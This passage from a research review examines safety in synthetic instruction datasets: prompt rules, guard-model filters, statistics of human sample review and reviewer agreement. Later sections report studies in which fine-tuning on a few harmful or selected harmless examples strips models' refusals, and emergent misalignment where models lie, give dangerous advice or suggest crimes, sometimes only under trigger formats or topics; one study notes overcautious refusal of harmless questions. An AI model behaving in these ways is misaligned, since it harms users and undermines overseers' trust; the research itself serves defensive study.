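Suppose a generator responds safely to a harmful prompt 10 percent of the time, and half of those safe responses are bare refusals while the other half include an explanation. The first term is then 2.30. If an instruction to refuse makes every response safe but 90 percent of them bare refusals, the second term adds 0.37. Filtering without the instruction would avoid the 0.37, but the developer would have to discard nine out of ten responses. For most purposes the instruction seems worth the distortion, especially if it also asks for an explanation.

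The loss of general ability looks small. With the rules in the prompt, the average score on four mathematics, knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 91.0 to 90.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and from 92.2 to 92.0 percent for Qwen3-14B.

Rules may harm the data more when they apply to the instructions. In Magpie, even a general-purpose system prompt made the instructions easier and lowered their quality. Xu and colleagues did not test a safety rule, so its effect could be larger or smaller. Magpie generates the instruction and the response in separate steps, so developers can avoid the problem by putting the rules only in the prompt for the response.

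### What rules would change in an ordinary dataset

Direct comparisons are scarce. None of these projects used the same generator to build two general-purpose instruction datasets, one with a safety rule and one without, and then counted the unsafe examples in each.

Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.32 percent of SynthQuestions examples, 3.60 percent as specialized advice and 0.72 percent for other reasons. The STAR-S rules reduced unsafe responses to disguised requests by about 80 percent. If a similar prompt had the same effect on everything except specialized advice, the 0.72 percent would fall to roughly 0.14 percent, but the total would fall only to about 3.74 percent. Under the same assumptions, the total for Magpie-Pro would fall from 0.65 to about 0.49 percent.

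The estimate assumes that the rules do nothing about specialized advice, which is a little pessimistic because the general rules in STAR-S call for accurate information. But none of its five safety rules mentions medical, legal or financial advice, and telling a generator to be accurate doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. A more specific rule might help more, such as one that allows the generator to state a dose only if the source document gives one and otherwise has it refer the user to a pharmacist.

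The share of examples that guard models flag might not show whether a rule against wrong medical advice worked. Guard models flag sound medical advice as well as bad advice, so a generator could correct most of its wrong doses and still have nearly as many flagged examples as before. People with medical knowledge would have to check the answers to count the wrong ones.

The missing experiment would compare examples generated with and without the rules. At Magpie's prices, generating 100,000 of each would cost between $24 and $220 in total, depending on the generator. Most of the experiment's cost would be paying doctors, lawyers and financial experts to read enough of both sets.

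## What human review of samples can and cannot show

Reading a few hundred random examples works well for finding problems that affect at least 1 percent of a dataset. Rules and a filter can make unsafe examples much rarer than that, and a review of this size will then probably find none even if hundreds remain. Many published reviews also checked whether the examples made sense, which does not show whether they were safe.

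### What published reviews checked

Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, built 10,254 examples for preference training. Each has a harmful instruction, a harmful response written by people, and a preferred response from GPT-4. One of the three researchers read 200 random examples. The instruction was valid in 97 percent, the preferred response was appropriate in 99 percent, and every part passed in 96 percent.

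A "valid" instruction here was one that could draw an unsafe answer, so the 97 percent figure doesn't measure safety. The 99 percent figure is closer to a safety measure. About two preferred responses failed, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.1 to 3.6 percent, or about 12 to 370 examples in the whole dataset. GPT-4 had already filtered its own responses before this review. When it answered 300 held-out instructions from the same project without a filter, it rated only 60 percent of its answers safe, so the filter probably explains much of the 99 percent.

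In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 18,749 examples to teach agents to carry out harmless tasks and refuse harmful ones. Three annotators read 100 of the instructions, half from the harmful categories and half from the benign ones. At least two annotators passed 93 percent of these instructions, and all three passed 88 percent. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.738.

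An instruction failed this review if it didn't fit its category or had an obvious logical flaw. A harmful request among the benign instructions would fail, but so would a request that made no sense, and Zhang and colleagues give one pass rate that doesn't separate the two. Even if none of the 50 benign instructions in the sample was harmful, the rate of harmful requests among all the benign instructions could be almost 6 percent. The annotators did not rate the responses.

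Some reviews don't cover safety. For *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), 50 people rated how well 100 rewritten survey questions kept their original meaning, and the average score was 4.6 out of 5. The paper's disclaimer says the quality of the generated text "was manually checked to ensure responsible usage", but gives no count of problems.

*UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 9.5 million examples in English and 13 Indian languages. Native speakers checked 500 samples for problematic content and flagged one, or 0.2 percent. The confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 1.1 percent, or 50 to 11,000 examples per million. The sample covered only five of the languages. The published scoring guide also describes problematic content mainly as harmful stereotypes and cultural insensitivity, so a reviewer could follow it and still approve a sample that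 gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

The clinician who reviewed the medical dataset MeditronFO read only 60 items. But if 6.7 percent of the items are unsafe, as that review suggested, a sample of 60 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one unsafe item. Small reviews can be very useful on a risky subject if the reviewer knows it well.

### How often reviewers agree

The three AgentAlign figures fit only one pattern of votes. Of the 100 instructions, 88 got a pass from all three annotators, five from two of them, one from only one, and six from none. The annotators were unanimous on 94 instructions, but of the 12 that at least one of them faulted, all three faulted only six.

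A larger test of safety labels gave a similar result. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people label the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. One marked 161 responses as harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.6 percent of the pairs, which implies these counts:

| | Other annotator: harmful | Other annotator: safe |
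| --- | --- | --- |
| One annotator: harmful | 93 | 68 |
| One annotator: safe | 10 | 879 |

Two annotators marked 171 responses as harmful between them, and both marked 93 of those (54 percent). If all 171 were harmful, the first annotator caught 161 (94 percent) and the second caught 103 (60 percent). The second annotator may have left some of the other 68 unmarked because of different standards rather than inattention, but it is impossible to tell which from the counts. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with the first annotator more often than the second annotator did.

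The judge marked 15.5 percent of this sample as harmful, compared with 3.7 percent of the full collection, so results from the sample don't carry over directly to ordinary instruction data.

Chance-corrected measures are awkward for rare harm. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "harmful" labels:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

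When nearly every example belongs to one class, chance agreement is close to 1, and a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, two annotators agreed on the variety of Arabic in 98.1 percent of 1,440 responses, but kappa was only 0.419 because almost all the responses were in standard Arabic. They agreed less often on whether the responses were safe (85.8 percent), but kappa was higher (0.714). For a dataset with few unsafe examples, reporting how many examples each reviewer flagged and how many both flagged is more informative.

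Agreement also depends on the type of harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, kappa for labeling responses harmful or safe averaged 0.31. It was only 0.09 for responses that expressed pity, and agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. The four annotators ranked the prompt categories in almost the same order of severity, but disagreed about how severe the prompts were, with median ratings from 2 to 4.

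Agreement between raters also seems to depend on which model wrote the text. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful four models' responses were. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, ranged from 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.818 for GPT-4o. The same statistical effect may partly explain this difference, since alpha tends to fall when a model's responses are all about equally harmful.

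Borderline examples are the hardest to label. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a project in which people relabeled WildGuardMix prompts whose existing labels differed from a strong guard model's answers. The new binary label differed from the old one for 27.5 percent of these prompts, and kappa among the new annotators was 0.55. Some of the guard model's apparent errors were therefore arguable or were labeling errors in the dataset.

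*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three causes of disagreement, with examples from language models that labeled safety data:

- **Operational failures.** The annotator does the wrong task, for instance by marking a refusal as unsafe because the request was harmful. Training and test questions can reduce these errors.
- **Ambiguous policy.** The instructions don't cover the case, such as a response that declines to give an answer but explains how to search for it. The developer can add a rule.
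- **Differing values.** People who understand the task and the policy still disagree, for example about sexual information. More training won't settle this, so the developer has to choose a standard and state it.

A review that reports only the majority label doesn't show where reviewers disagreed. If one of three reviewers recognizes a dangerous medical answer and the other two don't, the answer passes.

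### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of a dataset is unsafe and reviewers read n random examples, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure simplifies to

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This table applies the formula to a dataset of a million examples:

| Unsafe share | Unsafe examples in a million | Chance of at least one in a sample of 200 | Sample size for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
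| 1% | 10,000 | 87% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 33% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 10% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2% | 29,956 |

The size of a dataset has little effect on how informative a sample is, unless the sample is a large part of the dataset. A sample of 200 is about as informative for a dataset of 50,000 examples as for one of ten million.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the unsafe share when reviewers find nothing unsafe in a sample. If they find nothing in 200 examples, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the share is below about 1.5 percent, which still allows for up to about 15,000 unsafe examples in a million. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this limit to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of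 AI models.

Kaur also measures how well a clean sample, one with no unsafe examples, distinguishes between two possible unsafe rates. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new rule has cut the rate from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. A clean sample of 200 is 82 percent as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps to tell them apart. Finding exactly one unsafe example is somewhat more informative, since it is 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate. A clean sample is much stronger evidence when problems are common. For example, a clean sample of 458 is ten times as likely at a rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent.

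Standard formulas for survey sample sizes can mislead when the rate being estimated is very low. *NodeSyn* reports a human check of the automatic ratings of 4,459 conversations, for which the calculated minimum sample was 354, given a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Reviewers read 700 and found 60 errors, a rate of 8.6 percent with a margin of 1.9 points. That is precise enough for an error rate of 8.6 percent, but for a rate near 0.05 percent, a margin of 5 points would be a hundred times the rate itself.

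These calculations assume that reviewers recognize every unsafe example they read. If their recall is r, p in the formula becomes r × p. With a recall of 60 percent and an unsafe share of 0.2 percent, reviewers must read 2,495 examples instead of 1,497 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one unsafe example. At the same recall, a sample of 200 in which they find none rules out only rates above about 2.5 percent.

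Recall might be lower still when harm is very rare. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), five annotators judged synthetic online comments, half of which were harmful by design. In a dataset that is 0.05 percent unsafe, a reviewer would read about 2,000 examples for each unsafe one, and their attention might slip. A developer can measure reviewers' recall by mixing known unsafe examples into the sample without telling the reviewers which they are. If they catch 30 of 50, their recall is about 60 percent, at least for that kind of example.

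Two reviewers can make up for missed cases with less reading if they read different examples instead of the same ones. Like two guard models with independent misses, two reviewers who each have a recall of 60 percent can catch 84 percent of cases together, which reduces the required sample from 2,495 to 1,782 examples. But reading each of those examples twice takes 3,564 readings, while splitting the larger sample takes 2,495.

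A second reader is most useful for checking examples already flagged as unsafe. If a sample of 6,000 contains three unsafe examples, a reviewer who wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones will produce about 60 false alarms. Unless someone rechecks the flagged examples, the developer will estimate that about 1 percent of the data is unsafe, which is about 20 times the true share.

### A worked case with a rule, a filter and a review

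Suppose a generator writes a million examples, and 0.5 percent of them would be unsafe without a rule in the prompt. Adding the rule halves that rate. The developer then runs a filter that catches 80 percent of the remaining unsafe examples, and deletes everything it flags. These numbers are illustrative, but they are in the range of the evidence on rules and guard models.

| Stage | Unsafe examples | Share of the dataset |
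| --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguards | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| With the rule | 2,500 | 0.25% |
| After the filter | 500 | About 0.05% |

Together, the safeguards have removed 90 percent of the unsafe examples. If a reviewer now reads 200 random examples, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 10 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding an unsafe example, the reviewer would have to read about 6,000, or 10,000 if they recognize only 60 percent of the unsafe examples they read. A reviewer who reads 200 will probably find nothing unsafe, but that would probably have been true without the filter too, when 0.25 percent of examples were unsafe and a sample of 200 had a 61 percent chance of containing none.

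Estimating the rate takes more reading than detecting a single case. To measure a share of 0.05 percent to within half its value, reviewers need to read about 31,000 examples. To have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result when testing whether the rule halved the original rate, they would need about 9,400 examples from each version of the data. The amount of reading required is a serious obstacle to the missing experiment on rules in ordinary instruction data.

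The figure of 500 is also probably too low, because it assumes that the filter works as well on examples that get past the rule as it does on the original data. Suppose 3,000 of the original 5,000 unsafe examples are obvious and 2,000 are subtle, and the filter catches 95 percent of the obvious ones and 57.5 percent of the subtle ones. Its recall on the original data is then 80 percent. If the rule prevents 2,500 obvious examples and no subtle ones, it leaves 500 obvious and 2,000 subtle examples for the filter. The filter misses 25 obvious and 850 subtle ones, so 875 remain. Almost all of these are subtle, and human reviewers may also find them difficult.

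Multiplying the published strengths of several safeguards gives a best-case estimate of their combined effect. Reviewing a large enough random sample of the final dataset avoids this problem, because it measures how much unsafe content is left, whatever the safeguards did.

### Choosing which examples to read

Reviewers can find more unsafe examples by reading the ones most likely to be unsafe. Most guard models can give a score as well as a label, so a developer can rank the examples that passed the filter by score and have reviewers start with the riskiest.

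In the worked case, suppose that the 20,000 highest-scoring examples contain 300 of the 500 unsafe ones. A random sample of 200 from those 20,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one unsafe example, compared with 10 percent for 200 from the whole dataset. But a developer who reported the 1.5 percent rate among these riskiest examples as the rate for the whole dataset would overstate it 30-fold.

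Statisticians combine the two approaches in stratified sampling. They divide the data into groups, sample each at a different rate, and weight the results by the size of the group:

estimated unsafe total = sum over groups of (group size × unsafe found / examples read)

Here is how it might turn out for the worked case:

| Group | Size | Examples read | Unsafe found | Estimated unsafe total | 95% interval |
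| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest scores | 20,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 300 | 170 to 490 |
| All others | 980,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 196 | 5 to 1,090 |

The estimated total of 496 is close to the true number, but most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. The guard model scored these examples as safe, so it missed any unsafe ones among them. A developer who reads only high-scoring examples will never find these, so some random reading is necessary, even though it is tedious and turns up few unsafe examples.

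Sampling by topic has a different advantage, because examples can go to people qualified to judge them. Doctors can read the medical answers, lawyers the legal ones, and general reviewers the rest. It also works for dangers that a guard model is bad at scoring, such as a confident mistake about a drug. The topic labels have to be reasonably accurate, since a medical question labeled as cooking would go to the wrong reviewer.

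Equal samples from each topic or language also need weighting. Chitale and colleagues took the same number of examples from each of four task groups in each of five languages, which makes sense for comparing the groups. A simple average of these examples reflects the rate in the full dataset only if the groups are about the same size or have similar rates.

Even targeted reading may miss very rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produced a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. It proposes steering the model to make such outputs more common, then using rare-event statistics to estimate their normal probability. This could help a developer compare generators before producing any data, but the finished dataset would still need review because it also depends on the prompts, the source documents and the filter.

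### Using review to improve the rules and the filter

Deleting the unsafe examples that reviewers find does little by itself to reduce the total. A sample of 6,000 from the worked case contains about three of the 500 unsafe examples, so deleting them leaves about 497. If those three have a common cause, such as doses that the generator added to a source page, a new rule or a targeted search could remove a hundred more.

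Two projects have used human review mainly to find problems to fix. *Safety Pretraining* derived its rules for rewriting sensitive web pages from reading examples, and the MeditronFO developers changed their pipeline after the clinician's review. For this purpose, a small, deliberately varied sample is better than a random one.

After finding one unsafe example, a developer can look for others like it, starting with those that came from the same seed, source page or prompt, or that have a similar meaning. A computer can search the full million examples, so people need to read only the matches.

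Reviewers can also measure how well the filter works on the developer's own data by reading some of the examples it flagged and some it passed. This is better than relying on a benchmark. In the worked case, the filter correctly flags 2,000 examples, and if its false-positive rate is 0.5 percent, it wrongly flags another 5,000. Reviewers who read 300 of these 7,000 would find that about 29 percent are unsafe, which puts the number of unsafe examples caught between roughly 1,650 and 2,350.

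The number missed is much harder to estimate. If reviewers find three unsafe examples in 6,000 that the filter passed, the total missed could be anywhere from about 100 to 1,450. Even if the filter caught exactly 2,000, its recall could be anywhere from 58 to 95 percent. A developer who reads only flagged examples learns how many flags are correct but nothing about recall.

A sample that reviewers used to revise a rule can't show how well the new rule works. The developer has fixed the problems in those examples, so they will look better than the rest of the data. A fair test needs a fresh random sample from the new version of the data, and preferably the same kind of reviewer. The MeditronFO developers drew new examples, but language models judged them instead of a clinician, so the unsafe rates before and after the changes are hard to compare.

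Disagreements among reviewers are also useful. If two careful people disagree about whether an answer on self-harm is acceptable, the rule in the generation prompt is probably vague on that point, and the generator may handle such cases inconsistently.

### Time, cost and exposure

Published rates of pay give a rough idea of the cost. The annotators for *Beyond Static Benchmarks* earned $12 an hour, and those for *UPDESH* earned $2 for each example, which Chitale and colleagues describe as well above the usual rate. Shi and colleagues cite a cost of at least $60,000 for about 40,000 items in an Anthropic dataset of attacks on language models, or $1.50 each. The table assumes that reading one example takes two minutes:

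| Examples read | Hours | Cost at $12 an hour | Cost at $2 an example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 7 | $80 | $400 |
| 1,500 | 50 | $600 | $3,000 |
| 6,000 | 200 | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| 31,000 | 1,033 | $12,400 | $62,000 |

Two minutes may be too short for long answers, and experts cost far more. If a doctor takes five minutes per answer and charges $150 an hour, reading 6,000 answers costs $75,000, about 50 times the cost of generating all four million raw Magpie examples. A company that trains large models can afford to review 6,000 examples, but the review could easily be the most expensive part of a small academic project. This is probably why samples of 100 or 200 are so common.

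Reviewers may also have to read disturbing material, and how much depends heavily on the sampling method. In the worked case, 6,000 random examples would include about three unsafe ones, and some of those would be bad advice that is not disturbing to read. The 300 flagged examples would include about 86 unsafe ones. Reviewing a dataset of deliberate attacks or harmful requests is worse, because most of the material is meant to be harmful.

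One way to protect reviewers is to remove upsetting material before they see it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) filtered out toxic or potentially upsetting prompts before showing annotators the set used to check a model judge. The check therefore provides little evidence of how well the judge handles toxic prompts. Using the same filter in a safety review would remove many of the examples that most need reading.

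A developer can reduce reviewers' exposure without losing as much information by having a guard model sort the sample by category. Reviewers can then choose which categories to read, take breaks, and skip examples without giving a reason. The developer should count skipped examples separately, because treating them as safe would lower the estimated rate of unsafe content where that content is worst.

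## What leftover unsafe examples do to a model trained on them

Finding the last few hundred unsafe examples in a million takes a lot of reading, so developers need to know how much those examples would harm the student model. The audits suggest that a few tenths of a percent of examples are unsafe, excluding specialized advice. None of the experiments below trained the same student on a general instruction dataset with and without that much unsafe content, but they suggest that the direct effect is small and that the student's refusals depend more on the rest of the data.

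### Count and share

A few harmful examples can remove most of an aligned model's refusals if the model trains on nothing else. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. These are the shares that got a 5:

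| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

A million examples with an unsafe rate of 0.2 percent include 2,000 harmful ones, twenty times the largest number used in this test. But they also include 998,000 safe ones, so it matters whether the damage depends on the number of harmful examples or on their share of the data.

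*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) provides some evidence that the number of harmful examples matters. Its fine-tuning tests used harmful and harmless examples mixed at a set ratio. With 1,000 examples in the mix, 16 percent of the model's test responses were harmful, compared with 63 percent with 2,500 examples.

The image experiment in *No Safe Dose* points to the share. Its main models had the same design and trained from scratch on about eight million images each:

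| Unsafe training images | Unsafe generated images |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Nine tenths of the test prompts were adversarial. On the safe prompts, every model's rate was about 1 percent. A model trained on one million images with the same 1.2 percent unsafe share had about the same rate as the one trained on eight million. When the same 96,000 unsafe images made up 9.6 percent of a one-million-image dataset, the rate rose to 26.2 percent. Training for twice as long at a fixed share had almost no effect on the rate.

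These results may be compatible. The image models were trained until their unsafe rates had leveled off, while fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is short, so an aligned model may still be losing its refusals when training stops. If so, more data of the same kind would weaken them further.

In the image models, unsafe output rises fastest when the unsafe share of the training data is near zero. If the rise is roughly linear up to a share of 1.2 percent, a share of 0.3 percent would add about one percentage point of unsafe output, nearly all of it on adversarial prompts. The analogy with language models is loose, partly because these image models had no refusal training that unsafe examples could undo.

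The closest test with language models gave a similar figure. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had aligned models write their own safety examples, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary tasks, with these examples as 10 percent of the training mix. Typically, fewer than 10 percent of the responses the models wrote were unsafe. If the researchers sampled at random, unsafe responses made up less than 1 percent of the training mix. Deleting them lowered Llama 3's average rate of harmful responses from 5.99 to 4.99 percent, and OLMo 2's from 0.57 to 0.55 percent. But filters for odd wording, duplicates and relevance had already moved Llama 3's rate by up to half a percentage point in either direction, so a drop of one point is weak evidence.

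### Students that start without refusals

Training on leftover unsafe examples can make an already aligned model refuse less often. A base model rarely or never refuses to begin with, and learns to refuse mostly from examples of refusals.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained the base model LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Of the 50 responses to malicious instructions that they read, 44 were unsafe. Deleting a few leftover unsafe examples would hardly have helped, because the ordinary examples had trained the model to follow instructions and almost nothing in its training had taught it when to refuse.

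A model can learn some refusals from an aligned generator's data. Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on ShareGPT, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT, inherited some of ChatGPT's refusals. For a base model trained on the generator's data, a quality filter that removes these refusals could easily do more damage than the unsafe examples it leaves in.

### Wrong advice and emergent misalignment

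Specialized advice was the largest flagged category in Magpie and SynthQuestions, and some of that advice is probably wrong. A student can learn the wrong answers, and it may also develop emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

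Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that wrong advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields made GPT-4o misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested crimes when asked for quick ways to make money.

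Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones, and filters and reviewers are more likely to miss the subtle ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the normal one, so the original safety training gave no clear protection.

Wang and colleagues linked the change to a feature of the model's internal activity that is normally strongest on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation, like the persona selection model, starts from the characters a model learns in pre-training, some of which are bad. The model predicts wrong answers more easily when it leans toward a bad character, so training on such answers strengthens that character, including its other traits.

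They also varied the share of bad answers in a dataset of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, or once 75 percent of the coding answers were insecure. The internal feature was already clearly more active with 5 percent bad answers, when the behavioral tests still detected no misalignment.

The earlier rough estimate for SynthQuestions was 2,400 unsafe answers among the specialized advice, or 0.24 percent of the dataset. That share is about a hundredth of the one that caused misalignment in the health test, although the health test's dataset had fewer wrong answers, only 1,500. If the share matters more than the count, a dataset like SynthQuestions probably wouldn't cause broad misalignment.

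Standard tests can miss the misalignment that unsafe examples cause. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with good chat answers. On ordinary questions, the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mix. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resemble the insecure training data, a model trained on a mix with 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up only 5 percent of the mix.

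The subject of a prompt can trigger misaligned answers, just as its format can. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When Dubiński and colleagues reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers to one of them 8.7 percent of the time. Leftover errors in instruction data probably also cluster in particular subjects, such as medicine, so developers should test the student model on prompts that resemble the riskiest parts of the dataset.

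How the test prompts resemble the training prompts also matters. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated a prompt's domain (medicine, finance or sports) from its task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). They fine-tuned models on misaligned answers from one domain-task combination at a time and tested them on all twelve.

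Misalignment spread more easily to other domains than to other tasks. A student model that learns to give bad medical advice is therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad summaries of medical texts. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both can involve telling the user directly what to do. Misaligned answers were also more common for prompts that leave more room for a plausible harmful answer.

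Each of these training sets had about 4,100 examples, all misaligned, so they can't show what a small share of such examples does. Askin and colleagues varied the share in a small model that they pre-trained on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, and they labeled one "misaligned". They raised the share of that answer in pre-training from 32.5 to 100 percent, aligned the model, then misaligned it again on a single combination. As the pre-training share rose, the rate of misaligned answers in other domains increased from about 7 to 15 percent for the hardest task but stayed between 15 and 18 percent for the easiest.

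So bad examples from before safety training can still affect how a model responds to bad examples afterwards. But the lowest share of bad examples in this experiment was roughly a hundred times the likely unsafe rate in instruction data, and the "misaligned" answers weren't harmful.

Low rates of emergent misalignment are hard to interpret because a student model can show them without having trained on anything harmful. *Position* (2026), which argues for stronger evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning on two unusual but harmless datasets. Afterward, 5.9 and 4.5 percent of the coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0 percent in earlier research with misaligned code.

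### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Training on instruction data can also weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca for one pass, and the share of harmful requests whose responses received the worst harmfulness rating rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. Dolly, an instruction dataset that people wrote, had slightly smaller effects.

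He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. They removed openly harmful examples and refusals with keyword searches. From what was left, they selected 100 examples that affected the model in much the same way as harmful ones. After training on different sets, they tested the model on 520 harmful requests. These are the shares with fully harmful answers, using the better of two selection methods for each dataset:

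| Training data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 selected examples | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The original model gave no harmful answers, while a model trained on 100 openly harmful examples gave them 65.8 percent of the time. The worst 100 harmless examples in Alpaca did at least as much damage, and many of them were lists or mathematics questions.

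*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with statistical outliers. On the 1-to-5 scale, training on 100 outliers gave an average harmfulness score of 3.5 when they came from Alpaca and 3.7 when they came from Dolly. Random examples gave 1.1 and 1.2 respectively, and openly harmful examples gave 3.6.

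One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. If so, any training that changes how responses begin can weaken refusals, whatever the subject.

Results for full datasets are more relevant to ordinary developers, who wouldn't pick the worst 100 examples, but these results vary a lot. After training on all of Alpaca, the same Llama model had an average harmfulness score of 1.8 in tests by Qi and colleagues, 2.5 in those by He and colleagues, and 1.4 in those by Guan and colleagues, though the test requests, judges and training settings differed. Qi and colleagues found that high learning rates and small batches generally made the damage worse.

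Leftover unsafe examples could explain part of the effect. Keyword searches miss many of them, and if 0.3 percent of Alpaca's 52,000 examples were unsafe, that would be 156 examples, more than the largest dose in the first table. But they can't easily explain what happened when Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on grade-school math word problems, which are about as clean as training data gets. The model's rate of harmful responses to one set of adversarial prompts rose from 10.5 to 22.9 percent.

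The effect also depends on the student and on how the answers look. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, fine-tuned three aligned models on a harmless medical dataset. They then had another aligned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrite the answers as neatly itemized text with the same meaning, and trained on those. The table shows how often each student gave an unsafe response to plainly worded harmful questions:

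| Student | Before training | Original answers | Reformatted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 4.4% | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| Mistral | 16.0% | 41.2% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2 | 4.1% | 11.1% | 6.3% |

The study by He and colleagues linked list-formatted examples to less safe models, but here rewriting answers as lists made the students safer. This may be because the rewritten answers were closer in style to the students' safety training, not because they were lists.

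A developer who deletes phrases such as "as an AI" because they sound clumsy could weaken the student's refusals without changing any unsafe content. Li and colleagues also used a dataset about Singapore's culture, in which thousands of answers included such a phrase. After training on a reformatted version with these phrases, Llama 3 responded unsafely to 3.1 percent of the harmful questions, compared with 39.3 percent without them. Qwen2's rate rose only from 4.3 to 5.8 percent when the phrases were removed.

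*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites the studies by Qi and colleagues and He and colleagues as evidence that the choice of harmless training examples affects a model's safety. *DataShield* (2026) describes a method that scores harmless examples by how much they push a model toward complying with requests. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer than before the training.

Guard models would classify nearly all of this harmless data as safe. A developer could therefore remove every unsafe example from a dataset and still train a less safe student, so testing the student is necessary no matter how clean the data is.

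### Adding safety examples

The usual remedy is to add harmful requests paired with safe responses to the training data. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to their 20,000 Alpaca examples. Most of the responses were refusals that GPT-3.5 wrote. Adding 500 to 1,000 pairs, or about 2 to 5 percent of the mix, made LLaMA 7B much less harmful and didn't lower its scores on general benchmarks.

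When 2,000 safety examples made up about 9 percent of the training mix, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill weeds. Safety examples written as questions gave less protection against harmful instructions than examples written as instructions.

Safety examples can also offset harmful ones in the same dataset, at least partly. Qi and colleagues added them to the 100 harmful examples that had broken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals:

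| Safety examples added | Responses with the worst rating |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 23.0% |

The rate was still far above the original 1.8 percent even with one safety example for each harmful one. Adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca lowered the rate from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, and adding 1,000 lowered it no further.

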